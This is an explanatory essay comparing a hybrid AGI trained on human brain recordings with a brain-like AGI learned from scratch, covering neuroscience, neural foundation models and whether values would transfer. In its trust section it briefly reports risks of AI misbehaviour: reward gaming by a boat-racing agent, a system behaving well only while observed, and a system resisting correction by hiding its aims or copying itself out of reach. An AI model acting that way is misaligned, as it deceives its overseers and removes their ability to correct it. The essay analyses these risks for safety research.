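# Hybrid models trained on brain recordings versus brain-like AGI built from scratch

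## What are the two designs, and what would it mean to trust one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI would learn and make decisions on much the same principles as the human brain. Engineers might build it in two ways. In a hybrid design, they would train a neural network to predict recorded activity in the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. They would then connect the network to a separate, explicitly written module that supplies drives the recordings miss, such as hunger, loneliness or fear. In a from-scratch design, they would copy the brain's methods of learning but none of what it has learned. The network would start untrained and learn from simulated worlds or other data that involve no brain recordings, under a scoring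 rule the engineers choose.

Nobody has built either design, and few publications directly address which would deserve more trust. Most of the arguments come from writers who discuss only one of the two. The hybrid design is partly a reconstruction, because different people proposed its two halves.

### The brain in two parts

Both designs use a picture of the brain from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) separates brain regions that learn from scratch from those that don't. A region "learns from scratch" if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and improve only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A blank flash drive and a neural network with random starting weights both fit this definition. Byrnes puts the cortex (broadly defined to include the hippocampus), the striatum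 (a deeper structure with a large part in choosing actions) and the cerebellum in this class, and calls them the learning subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The remaining tenth or less, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem.

On this view, a newborn's cortex is "empty" only in the sense that it lacks content. The genome still gives it learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. The steering subsystem can also change during life. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter going up in a computer program, rather than to a model of the world.

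The steering subsystem controls some behaviour by itself. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit detects an approaching bird and makes the mouse run, with no help from the cortex. The steering subsystem also sends the training signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

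Some physical evidence fits the division. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed recent atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain into thousands of molecular types. Most neurons are in regions such as the cortex and cerebellum, but most of the variety is in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep structures. As learning regions grow, they add neurons much faster than types of neuron, whereas in steering regions the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons. Their explanation is that a general learning machine can repeat one module, while innate rules need specialised parts for each problem. Even swallowing requires a circuit that times dozens of muscles while adjusting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

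This supports a division of labour fairly well, but is weaker support for an empty cortex. Repeated hardware could in principle still hold innate content in its connections, and the two neuroscientists did not arrive at their framework independently, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, a dispute that bears mainly on the from-scratch design. The cell counts do suggest that engineers may be able to specify the learning part fairly briefly and then train it for a long time, but would have to specify many separate details to copy the human steering part faithfully.

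### Reward and value

Byrnes holds that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that AI researchers have yet to invent. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, gets a score, and changes to score better next time. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab give the simple examples of rewarding a household robot for each object it puts away and for not letting its battery run flat. "Model-based" means that the system also learns how its surroundings work and uses this to predict the results of its plans before acting. The robot can predict, for example, that a trip to the far end of the building will leave it without enough charge to get back.

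Reward often arrives late. The chess program AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and nothing along the way tells it whether a move was good. To choose a move in the middle of a game, it needs an estimate of how promising each position is. That estimate is the value function, and the system has to learn it. In the textbook version, the value V(s) of a situation s is the total reward the system can expect from s onwards, with distant rewards counting for a little less than near ones. After each step the learner works out how wrong its estimate was:

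error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is its new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks future rewards. A positive error means things are going better than expected, so the learner raises its estimate for s. The activity of some dopamine neurons in animals closely tracks this error, which is one reason neuroscientists think the brain does something similar.

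For trust, the important difference is that engineers write the reward function, which anyone with access to the code can read, while the system learns its value function from experience. The value function guides the system's choices from moment to moment. A robot rewarded for staying charged may come to place a high value on the room with the charger, then on the caretaker who unlocks that room, and then on keeping the caretaker happy, even though none of these appears in its reward function. Byrnes traces every human desire, including compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, though some of those links must be long.

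A readable reward function can also fail to capture what its author intended. Chen and Macosko recall a program for a boat-racing game that circled forever collecting power-ups because this scored more than winning the race. An inspector could have read that scoring rule in a minute without foreseeing the result.

### A middle way between copying a brain and ignoring it

The idea behind the hybrid's first half goes back at least to *WBE and DRL* (Gwern, 2018), which discussed an approach that a Reddit commentator called starspawn0 had pointed out a year earlier. Gwern observed that people who talked about artificial brains usually meant either training networks from scratch, with at most loose inspiration from biology, or scanning one particular brain and reproducing it neuron by neuron, which is called whole brain emulation.

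Emulating a human brain is an enormous job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that the brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between them. At about 100 bits per synapse, the wiring alone would take up roughly two petabytes, and a scanner would have to resolve details of around 15 nanometres to read it. The wiring would be useless without the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and change over time.

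Gwern proposed using brain activity as extra training data for an ordinary neural network, which would take far fewer resources. In the essay's procedure, researchers show the same images to many people and record their brain activity. They adjust the network so that its internal activity matches one person's slightly better, then repeat with another person. Other variants use the recordings more loosely. One would train the network to treat two pictures as similar in meaning if they produce similar brain activity. Another could use a person's gaze during a video game to show the network which parts of the screen matter.

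Gwern gives two accounts of what such a network would take from the brain. The essay's summary describes imitating "an average brain", which suggests copying what human brains contain. Later, Gwern aims to capture the generic algorithm that every brain runs in a slightly different form. A network that captured only this algorithm would be close to a from-scratch design with a better starting point. The hybrid depends on the first account. It also adds a separate component for drives, which Gwern's proposal lacks. For reward, Gwern suggests using people's brain responses as the signal, especially for things they find hard to put into words, such as moral judgements or feelings of safety.

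Gwern found it surprising that the prototypes worked at all, but thought more ordinary data would probably have done as well or better. Later versions of the idea remain partial. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) uses recordings to supplement text and images, and sets aside a model trained on brain data alone. Its premise is that what people write or do is a narrow projection of what goes on in their brains. Here B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is the person's observable actions, and B*(t) is whatever a scanner records. Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t) contains useful parts of B(t) that never show up in A(t), so a model trained on recordings could learn things that no amount of text would teach it. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso writes from a neurotechnology company, which has a stake in the idea.

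Researchers have meanwhile begun "brain-tuning" language models, adjusting them on brain recordings from people taking in natural material such as speech. According to The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, the purpose is a better stand-in for the brain in scientific work. Companies are interested too. Netholabs wants to train large models on recordings from living systems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Flourish is pursuing AI that uses far less power than language models do.

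### The designs part by part

A recording-trained model is a neural network that learns to predict measured brain activity from what a person sees and hears, from behaviour, or from brain activity a moment earlier. A drive module is a separate, explicitly specified component that computes rewards and internal states such as hunger. The hybrid joins a recording-trained model of the cortex to a drive module.

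| | Hybrid | From-scratch design |
|---|---|---|
| Where the learned part comes from | A network that has learned to predict human cortical activity | A brain-like learning algorithm with random starting weights |
| Where the drives come from | A drive module that engineers write | A reward function that engineers write |
| What data it uses | Brain recordings, plus the matching stimuli or behaviour | Simulated worlds, human text, robot experience |
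| Whether it learns after deployment | Undecided: builders could freeze the network or let it go on learning | Yes, continuously |

The last row leaves out a difficulty for the hybrid. Most work on brain emulation uses what *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls a frozen-weights approximation, in which the simulated neurons pass signals to one another but their connections never change. Such an emulation cannot learn or form new memories, and its behaviour may stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. A recording-trained model plausibly has a milder form of the same problem, because recordings show what neurons did but contain little information about how synapses change over days. If the builders want the hybrid to keep learning, they will probably have to get a learning rule from another source.

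On the other side, "artificial data" is a loose label for very different kinds of material, none of it collected by measuring brains. A simulated world might contain only physics and objects, or it might also contain simulated people, whose behavior someone has to decide. Robot experience comes from real places and real people, but collecting it is slow and costs money. Human text is hardly artificial, since it is full of people's opinions, jokes and grudges, and a network that starts empty could learn a great deal about people from it.

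Byrnes does not think the choice of body matters much. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he expects that engineers could supply a virtual body, a robot or simulated hormones if intelligence turned out to need them. He describes a system that learns first in a "childhood environment" the programmers design, then keeps learning in the real world.

Current frontier language models are neither of these designs. Their developers train them first on text and other human-made data, then adjust them with reinforcement learning, often using a reward model that estimates which answers people would prefer. Donoso points out that this training uses no brain recordings. The models also don't run the continuously learning, brain-like algorithm that Byrnes has in mind. In Donoso's notation, they learn from A(t), while a hybrid would learn from B*(t). In one respect, though, a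 hybrid is closer to a language model than to brain-like AGI built from scratch, because it begins by imitating people and learns from reward afterwards. Byrnes warns that we can infer little about brain-like AGI from the good behaviour of language models, because he thinks that behaviour comes from imitation and brain-like AGI would rely on reinforcement learning. It is unclear how far this warning applies to a hybrid, which would use both imitation and reinforcement learning.

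### What only the hybrid has

Both designs have a place in the code for an explicit reward function, so human-like drives are not a feature that only the hybrid can have. Byrnes describes a "slot" where the programmers of a brain-like AGI can put anything they like. If one team wrote a good drive module for a hybrid, with something like compassion in it, another team could put the same module into a from-scratch system. If nobody knows how to write compassion as code, neither team can give its system compassion this way.

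So the drive module cannot be what makes the hybrid more trustworthy. Only the hybrid has a cortical prior, which is the set of tendencies in perception, thought and action that the model takes from human data before any further training. A case for the hybrid has to show that this prior contributes something to trustworthiness that a good reward function and a good upbringing could not provide as well.

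However, a drive module cannot recognise the situations it is meant to reward until something links its signals to concepts in the cortex. In Byrnes's design, learned predictors that he calls thought assessors make this link. The same module might be easier to connect to one kind of cortex than to the other, but that advantage would still come from the cortex.

### Four things that trust could mean

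A system can be like a human without being trustworthy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that even a full emulation of a person would be clearly safer to rely on than other AI, and a hybrid would preserve much less of a person than an emulation would. It is more useful to ask about properties that someone could check. The four that matter here are acceptable motives, predictable behaviour, inspectability and correctability. A person can easily have some of these properties and lack others. A devoted surgeon who never takes advice has good motives but is very hard to correct, and an official known to take bribes at a set price is predictable but has bad motives.

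A system's motives are what it is trying to bring about. Byrnes defines technical alignment as getting an AGI to have the motives its designers intended. Outsiders need a stricter standard, because a system could match its designers' wishes exactly and still have goals that the rest of the world would reject. Good behavior under observation is only partial evidence of good motives, since a capable system with bad motives would also have good reason to behave well while its makers were deciding whether to keep it running.

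Good motives do not guarantee predictable behaviour. Byrnes separates the two because an AGI that wants exactly what its designers intended can still blunder into a catastrophe. People can test predictability by forecasting what the system will do in many different situations and counting how often they are right. A human-like cortex might make the forecasts easier, since people practise predicting each other's behaviour all their lives. But if the system keeps learning, the results describe only how it behaved at the time of the test. Byrnes thinks the effects of a designed childhood would largely wear off after long enough in the real world.

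Inspectability, or auditability, is how far an outsider can check what a system is trained to want, what it has come to want, and why it acts as it does. The first can be read from an explicit reward function. The other two depend on what the system has learned, and Byrnes is pessimistic about reading that in a brain-like AGI. Some of its knowledge may be hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a good salesperson. Even if researchers could make sense of one entry in its model of the world, there would be millions more, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that kept pausing its system to study it could also lose to a rival that didn't.

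Correctability is whether people can switch the system off, edit it or retrain it when it goes wrong. Researchers routinely rely on this when they train an agent, see it misbehave, turn it off, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to work well for years and then fail abruptly, once a system with the wrong motives can plan well enough to treat its own correction as an obstacle. It might hide its aims or copy itself somewhere out of reach. Both designs also share a more ordinary limit: engineers can change a reward function quickly, but the change may not undo what the value function has already learned.

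## What does a model learn from brain recordings, and what does it miss?

How useful the hybrid's cortical prior is depends on what a network can learn from recordings of the cortex. Nobody has trained a network that could serve as an artificial cortex. The closest are a few models that neuroscientists built to predict brain activity in mice or people.

### How the training works

Suppose a person or an animal watches a film while a machine records activity in its brain. Researchers cut the recording into short stretches, and training repeats the same steps for each one:

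1. The network receives the film, and in some designs also measurements of behaviour or of brain activity from a moment earlier.
2. It computes a predicted level of activity for every neuron, or every patch of brain, that the machine recorded.
3. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between predicted and measured activity into a single number.
4. An algorithm changes each of the network's weights slightly, in the direction that makes this number smaller.

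The researchers then test the network on films they held back from training. They usually report the correlation between predicted and measured activity, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

If y is the measured activity and r the prediction, the simplest loss is the squared error, (y − r)², averaged over all the measurements. For counts of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, a common choice is the Poisson loss, summed over neurons and moments in time:

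loss = Σ (r − y log r)

If a neuron fired 3 spikes, this formula gives about −0.30 for a prediction of 3, 0.62 for a prediction of 6 and 1 for a prediction of 1. Only their relative size matters, and the correct prediction gives the lowest value. The Poisson loss suits spikes because the spike counts of busy neurons vary more from moment to moment than those of quiet ones, so missing by two spikes is a worse error for a quiet neuron.

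Researchers usually want to pool data from several brains, but no neuron in one mouse has an exact counterpart in another. So they split the network into a shared core and a readout for each brain. The core turns the inputs into features, and the readout specifies how the activity of each neuron in that brain depends on those features. An error on one animal's data changes both that animal's readout and the core, so the core gradually comes to represent what the brains have in common.

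### Two models of the mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind for the mouse visual cortex. The researchers used genetically modified mice whose neurons fluoresce when active, and imaged the neurons through a window in the skull. The mice watched videos with their heads held still, but could run on a treadmill.

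The network has four modules. The perspective module uses eye tracking and the screen's position to calculate what image fell on the retina. The modulation module takes in running speed and pupil size, which are rough signs of how active and alert the mouse is. Both feed into the core, which holds most of the network's capacity and keeps a memory of recent frames. The readout gives each neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights on the core's features.

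The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons, then froze it and fitted only the other three modules to new mice. Models with the frozen core needed less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse to score above 0.65, on a scale corrected for noise in the recordings. Models trained separately for each mouse needed more than an hour. The advantage also held for moving dots and noise patterns, although the training data contained only natural videos.

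The model also got some details of single neurons right. For neurons that respond strongly to edges at a particular angle, its estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees. The readout weights also helped predict a neuron's anatomical type, with 32% accuracy across 11 types, compared with 9% for guessing.

So a network can learn something general about mouse visual cortex from a few animals, and researchers can apply it to others. *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, reports that such models also generalise partially across species, brain regions and tasks. This is encouraging for the hybrid, which needs its cortex to be more than a record of a few individuals. But what researchers transferred between mice was a way of responding to pictures, and Wang and colleagues describe their model as limited to parts of the visual system during passive viewing.

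*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested how much the approach improves with more data. Its dataset covers 3.1 million neurons from 73 mice, recorded over 323 sessions, and contains more than 150 billion "neural tokens", each a single sample of one neuron's activity.

OmniMouse can take past brain activity as an input, which Wang and colleagues' model cannot. During training, the researchers hid parts of the data in 119 different patterns and had the network fill them in. In one pattern, the network gets one second of activity and has to forecast the next second. In others, it also gets the video or the activity of neighbouring neurons. The network can also estimate how fast the mouse is running from its neural activity.

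A version with 80 million parameters (adjustable weights) reached a correlation of 0.25 when forecasting from past activity alone, and 0.34 when it also had the video. A version with 1 million parameters reached 0.18 on the forecasting task, while increasing the size to 300 million brought no gain over 80 million. These correlations are lower than those of Wang and colleagues partly because they are calculated against single, noisy responses, with no correction for noise.

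More data did improve forecasting. When Willeke and colleagues went from 8 sessions to 323, a 5-million-parameter model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.22, and from 0.25 to 0.32 with the video. They conclude that these models are limited by the supply of recordings, whereas language models have had enough data to keep improving as developers made them bigger. Still, the improvement was fairly modest for 40 times as many sessions. The team suggests that richer data might lead to sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models, but they have not observed this. For now, builders of a hybrid could not make up for limited recordings by training a larger network.

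### What the human models can predict

Researchers can't use the mouse methods on healthy people, so most models trained on human brain recordings rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It is safe and covers the whole brain, but its measurements are slow and blurred.

TRIBE v2 is the best-known recent example. Researchers at Meta trained it on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people who watched films or listened to stories, and tested it on 695 others (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). The network passes the video, sound and transcript through three existing AI models, whose weights stay fixed. A trainable part then combines the results over 100-second windows, and a final layer for each person predicts activity at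 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions. In a tenth of the training cases, the researchers replaced the personal layer with a general one so that the model could also predict the responses of people who had not been scanned.

On the highest-quality test data, the predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the average response of a group of new people, about twice the figure for a typical member of the group. The model also reproduced classic findings, such as a region that responds especially to faces. Its score rose with more hours of training data per person and showed no sign of levelling off. But the rise was logarithmic. Each doubling of the data added about the same amount to the score, so each further gain of that size required twice as much additional data as the last.

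Much of what TRIBE v2 can do with a film comes from its three fixed AI models, which learned from ordinary text, audio and video. From the brain scans, it learned how to map those models' features onto a cortex. In a hybrid built this way, a large part of the "human" cortex would come from the same sort of data that language models use.

*RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026) goes further by adjusting the underlying speech model itself on the brain data. The model was trained on recordings of six people who each watched the television series *Friends* in a scanner for about 39 hours, and it received only the soundtrack as input. It divides each prediction into a part that all listeners share and a smaller part for the individual. In tests on 324 cases of a new listener hearing a story or an audiobook, it predicted the average response better than TRIBE v2 in the areas that process sound and in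 the language areas of the temporal lobe, with a much smaller network. TRIBE v2 did better in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain.

Five minutes of scans from a new listener were enough to improve the predictions for that person. The improvement was largest in the higher language areas, where people differ most. This matters for Gwern's idea of imitating an average brain, because the average matches any one listener well in early auditory areas but misses much of what an individual's brain does in the higher areas. An average of those higher areas might not closely resemble any actual person.

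Moussa and Toneva also trained a version that covers the whole cortex. Its predictions had a correlation with the group average of about 0.17 in the language areas of the frontal lobe, but only 0.08 in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that matters a great deal for motives and helps people judge how much they want something. That accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The experiment may partly explain this weak result, since people listening to a story have few choices to make, and their responses in this region agreed with one another even less.

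Adding more recordings doesn't always help. When Moussa and Toneva added 63 hours of recordings from people listening to a different set of stories, the average correlation on four test stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. They suspect differences between the datasets need more careful handling.

### What the recordings leave out

The mouse models cover only visual cortex. TRIBE v2 covers the whole surface of the human cortex and eight deeper regions, including the hippocampus, the amygdala, the thalamus, parts of the striatum and the fluid-filled lateral ventricles. It leaves out the hypothalamus and brainstem, the core of Byrnes's steering subsystem. Its scores for the deeper regions were two to three times lower than for the cortex.

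A gap in recordings of the steering subsystem matters even though the hybrid's drive module is supposed to replace that subsystem. The steering subsystem was active in every participant during every scan, so its effects on the cortex are mixed into the recordings, but the signals that caused them are missing.

The coarse resolution of fMRI in space and time also hides much of what neurons do. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each of TRIBE v2's 20,484 points represents nearly 800,000 of them on average. If some neurons at one point respond more strongly to food when a person is hungry, and others respond less, the total may hardly change. The blood response peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it, whereas neurons signal within milliseconds.

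Some information is lost in the model rather than the scanner. To keep the data manageable, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the video features over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. They expected this to hurt predictions in early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that d'Ascoli and colleagues did not test whether the model reproduces that map. A model can therefore score well overall without being tested on basic properties of the cortex.

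Brain recordings also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole circuits respond to the same input, and hunger, fear and tiredness exert much of their influence on the cortex through such chemicals. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of these signals in the brains they study, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary fMRI measures none of them directly.

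### A worked example: hunger that nobody recorded

Imagine a unit in the cortex that fires 10 spikes a second at the sight of food when a person is hungry, and 2 when the person has just eaten. The researchers show the participants many pictures of food but make no note of who is hungry, and both states are equally common. Given a picture of food, the network must produce one prediction, p, for both. Its average squared error is:

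½(10 − p)² + ½(2 − p)²

The average squared error is smallest at p = 6, where it equals 16. Predicting either 10 or 2 would give an average of 32. The trained model therefore predicts 6, although the unit doesn't fire at that rate in either state. The Poisson loss would lead to the same prediction, because it is also lowest at the average.

The model's best prediction depends on what share of the recordings came from people who had eaten. If four-fifths were made after lunch, it would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. If everyone had eaten, it would be 2, and the model would then do perfectly on any further test with well-fed people, even though it contained nothing about hunger.

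Now suppose engineers connect a drive module that computes a hunger level. The network has inputs for pictures and sound, but none for hunger. The engineers could add one, but the recordings contain no examples labelled with hunger levels, so the network couldn't learn from them that this input should raise the unit's firing from 2 to 10. The engineers would have to choose the effect themselves or collect new data.

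One reply is that hunger can be detected from activity in the cortex. Willeke and colleagues estimated pupil size and running speed from neural activity with correlations of about 0.75, so visual cortex carries traces of the body's state. If hunger leaves similar traces, a model that takes past activity as an input might detect them and correctly predict 10 or 2. That would be an improvement, but it would work only while the model was receiving recordings from a living brain. A working hybrid would have to run on its own earlier predictions, and something would still have to put it into the hungry state to begin with.

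Researchers also can't easily tell from prediction scores when a model handles internal states badly. When Wang and colleagues removed the module for running speed and pupil size, accuracy fell by only 2.8%. In an experiment where mice mostly watch videos, a model can score well with almost no information about how the animal is feeling.

### Different models can fit the same data

Engineers might try to find the pattern of activity that goes with hunger and switch it on directly. Whether this would work depends on what causes what inside the network, and recordings of people watching films are poor evidence about causes.

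If two brain regions, A and B, always become active together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third region may drive both. Three networks wired in these three ways could predict the recordings equally well. Only an intervention would distinguish them. For example, stimulating A would activate B only in the network where A drives B. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. In flies and mice, researchers often do this with light, after genetically modifying the neurons to respond to it, but this is rarely possible in people.

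Connecting a drive module would be an intervention of the same kind. It would alter the network's activity in ways that no film altered the participants' brain activity, so a good score on new films would be weak evidence about how the network would behave with the module connected. People in these studies also had very little to do. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer, not as something that produces behaviour. The model outputs a map of predicted blood oxygen, and turning that map into speech or action would take further components. A cortical prior from today's human recordings would therefore consist mostly of tendencies in perception and in understanding language, with little about how people plan, choose or act.

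Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the causes inside. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. The mouse and human models above were trained on far more information about the brain than a diary contains, but they are still much closer to simulations. None of them includes the brain's wiring, and their training doesn't force the network's internal steps to match those of a cortex.

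Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, also caution against treating predictive success as sufficient. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, think the opacity of such networks limits what they can teach us about the brain. They have begun testing the internal units of Wang and colleagues' mouse model one by one, much as a physiologist would test neurons. Work like this could eventually show whether a model gets its answers in a brain-like way. Until then, it is safest to assume that the model resembles a human cortex in situations similar to those in the recordings, but may not elsewhere.

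### How quickly recordings are improving

Much better human data would weaken several of these objections. Recordings that resolve single human neurons come only from clinical settings, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and each covers a tiny volume of brain. Researchers can record far more neurons in mice, about a million at once, but this is still one or two per cent of a mouse's brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

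Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and how often the equipment samples them, grew about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If that trend continued and every doubling went into recording more neurons, going from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take about 40 years. Recordings in people start from far fewer than a million neurons, however, and the trend comes mostly from methods that researchers can use only in animals.

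A new technique could beat this trend, but Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future, because the physical obstacles are too severe. They recommend learning to predict what neurons do from their wiring and molecular make-up, which researchers can study in dead tissue without a time limit. This would bring the hybrid closer to whole brain emulation, so the hybrid would lose much of its appeal as a cheaper alternative.

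Some of the gaps could be narrowed with existing scanners by recording what state people are in. If nobody notes how hungry they are, ten times as many hours of scanning would only give a more precise average across hunger levels. Scanning the same people before and after a meal, and labeling each scan, would at least give the network an input for hunger and some evidence of what it does. The same approach could work for tiredness or mild anxiety. It would be much harder for strong fear or long-term loneliness, which researchers cannot ethically produce in volunteers.

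## Would human values come with the learned cortex?

The boldest hope for the hybrid is that a network trained on human brains would want roughly what humans want. Nobody appears to have published a complete argument for this kind of value inheritance, but its parts turn up in work on brain emulation and brain-trained AI. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. The cortex stores an adult's values.
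2. Recordings of the cortex capture those values.
3. A model that learns to predict the recorded activity will also act on the values.
4. The values survive when the system goes on learning.

"Values" here means whatever a person cares about enough to act on, from enjoying company to refusing to cheat a stranger. If all four premises held, engineers could give a machine human motives without knowing how to write those motives as code. If any of them failed, the hybrid might still see and talk much as a person does, but its motives would come mainly from its drive module. One premise, that the values survive further learning, depends a good deal on how engineers train the finished system. The other three are claims about brains and models of brains, and there is some evidence on each.

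### The case for emulations, and how much of it carries over

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument that whole brain emulations would be a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) restates his three reasons. People and emulations should be able to reason about each other much as people already do. An emulation should also have motives and values like those of the humans it came from. And because emulation needs enormous investments in scanning and recording equipment, the world would probably have warning and time to prepare.

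Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. People may not be able to follow the thinking of an emulation that runs much faster than they do. Human motives include aggression and power-seeking. The first rough emulations might also speed up work on the next ones, so the warning time could be short. But they argue that emulations only have to be safer than other ways of reaching AGI.

It is fair to judge the hybrid by that standard too, comparing it with the from-scratch design. The argument about warning time does little to support the hybrid, since much of its appeal is that it needs far less scanning than an emulation. The argument about mutual understanding would apply to the extent that the hybrid perceives and reasons like a person. The argument about values is the least secure when applied to the hybrid, because an emulation would get its values from a copy of the whole brain,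 including the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas a hybrid copies only the cortex.

The closest thing to a hybrid that Mineault and colleagues discuss is an "embodied digital twin". Researchers would train a model on recordings of brain activity, behaviour and the body, put it in a virtual body, and hope it would acquire human safety properties along with human abilities. The definition of success they borrow from Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg is demanding. A simulation that starts from the state of the brain and body at one moment must predict their state at all later times to within a fixed error. That state can include the chemicals that modulate neurons, the load on each muscle and the wiring that holds the person's memories. A hybrid would leave out most of this, so even a sound argument for trusting a digital twin would need extra support to apply to a hybrid.

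### Where an adult keeps their values

Byrnes's account of the brain seems at first to rule out human values coming with the learned cortex. He traces human motives to the steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues for mapping the wiring of these regions because he thinks circuits there produce the social instincts behind friendship and morality. If engineers worked out the cortex first, he fears, they could build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. He also worries that an emulation with the wrong innate drives might be as clever as the person it copied but would lack what made that person safe.

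This argument is about where values come from, however, and an adult's values could have come from the steering subsystem but now be stored in the cortex. For example, a girl who feels awful whenever she hurts a friend might become an adult who never makes cruel jokes. Her restraint might now depend on what her cortex has learned, on a fresh pang from the steering subsystem each time she thinks of such a joke, or on both. Byrnes leaves some room for stored values. He suggests that researchers might run an emulation with faulty drives for a minute or so, before it became deranged, and ask it what felt wrong.

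Brain injuries provide some evidence on this. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, helps people weigh up rewards, punishments and social situations. The review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* discusses two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged very early. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well, yet both stole, lied and threatened or attacked people. Neither showed remorse or could keep a job. When researchers gave the two adults moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do.

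People who suffer similar damage as adults also make bad decisions and often wreck their social lives. But they can still explain moral rules, and the team that studied the two early cases had rarely seen theft or violence among more than 25 patients with adult damage. Later research compared the two groups' moral judgements (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*). Patients with early damage were unusually willing to approve of breaking moral rules, or physically hurting someone, for their own benefit. Those with adult damage rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did.

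*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* offers one explanation, that people injured later can compensate with experience they gained while the region was intact. If so, what an adult's brain has learned includes moral knowledge that no longer depends entirely on the region that helped to acquire it. This supports the premise that the cortex stores values, although the injuries do not show exactly where the surviving knowledge is.

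The support is limited because both groups of patients still had a working hypothalamus and brainstem. These cases don't show what an adult cortex would value without signals from the steering subsystem, or with signals from an engineer's imitation of it. Early injuries of this kind are also very rare, and one of the two patients had damage well beyond the ventromedial region. Early damage may also harm distant parts of the brain if they need signals from this region to develop normally.

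The early cases also suggest a risk for the from-scratch design. Those two patients presumably had ordinary human drives and had loving, attentive parents, yet they did not develop an ordinary conscience. A team that wrote an excellent reward function and designed a kind childhood could still fail if its learning algorithm lacked whatever the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contributes. A hybrid might avoid that risk by starting from cortices that had already been through a normal childhood.

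### What recordings contain about values

Brain scans contain some information about what people value. Donoso reviews experiments that link the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to valuing very different goods on something like a common scale. Activity in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex tracks the size of rewards and how much people are willing to pay. Donoso's list of valuation regions also includes the insula, which is part of the cortex, and the ventral striatum and amygdala, which lie beneath it. A model of the cortex alone would therefore miss part of the valuation network, in addition to the hypothalamus.

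These findings come from experiments in which people received rewards or made choices, not from the film and story recordings behind today's human models.

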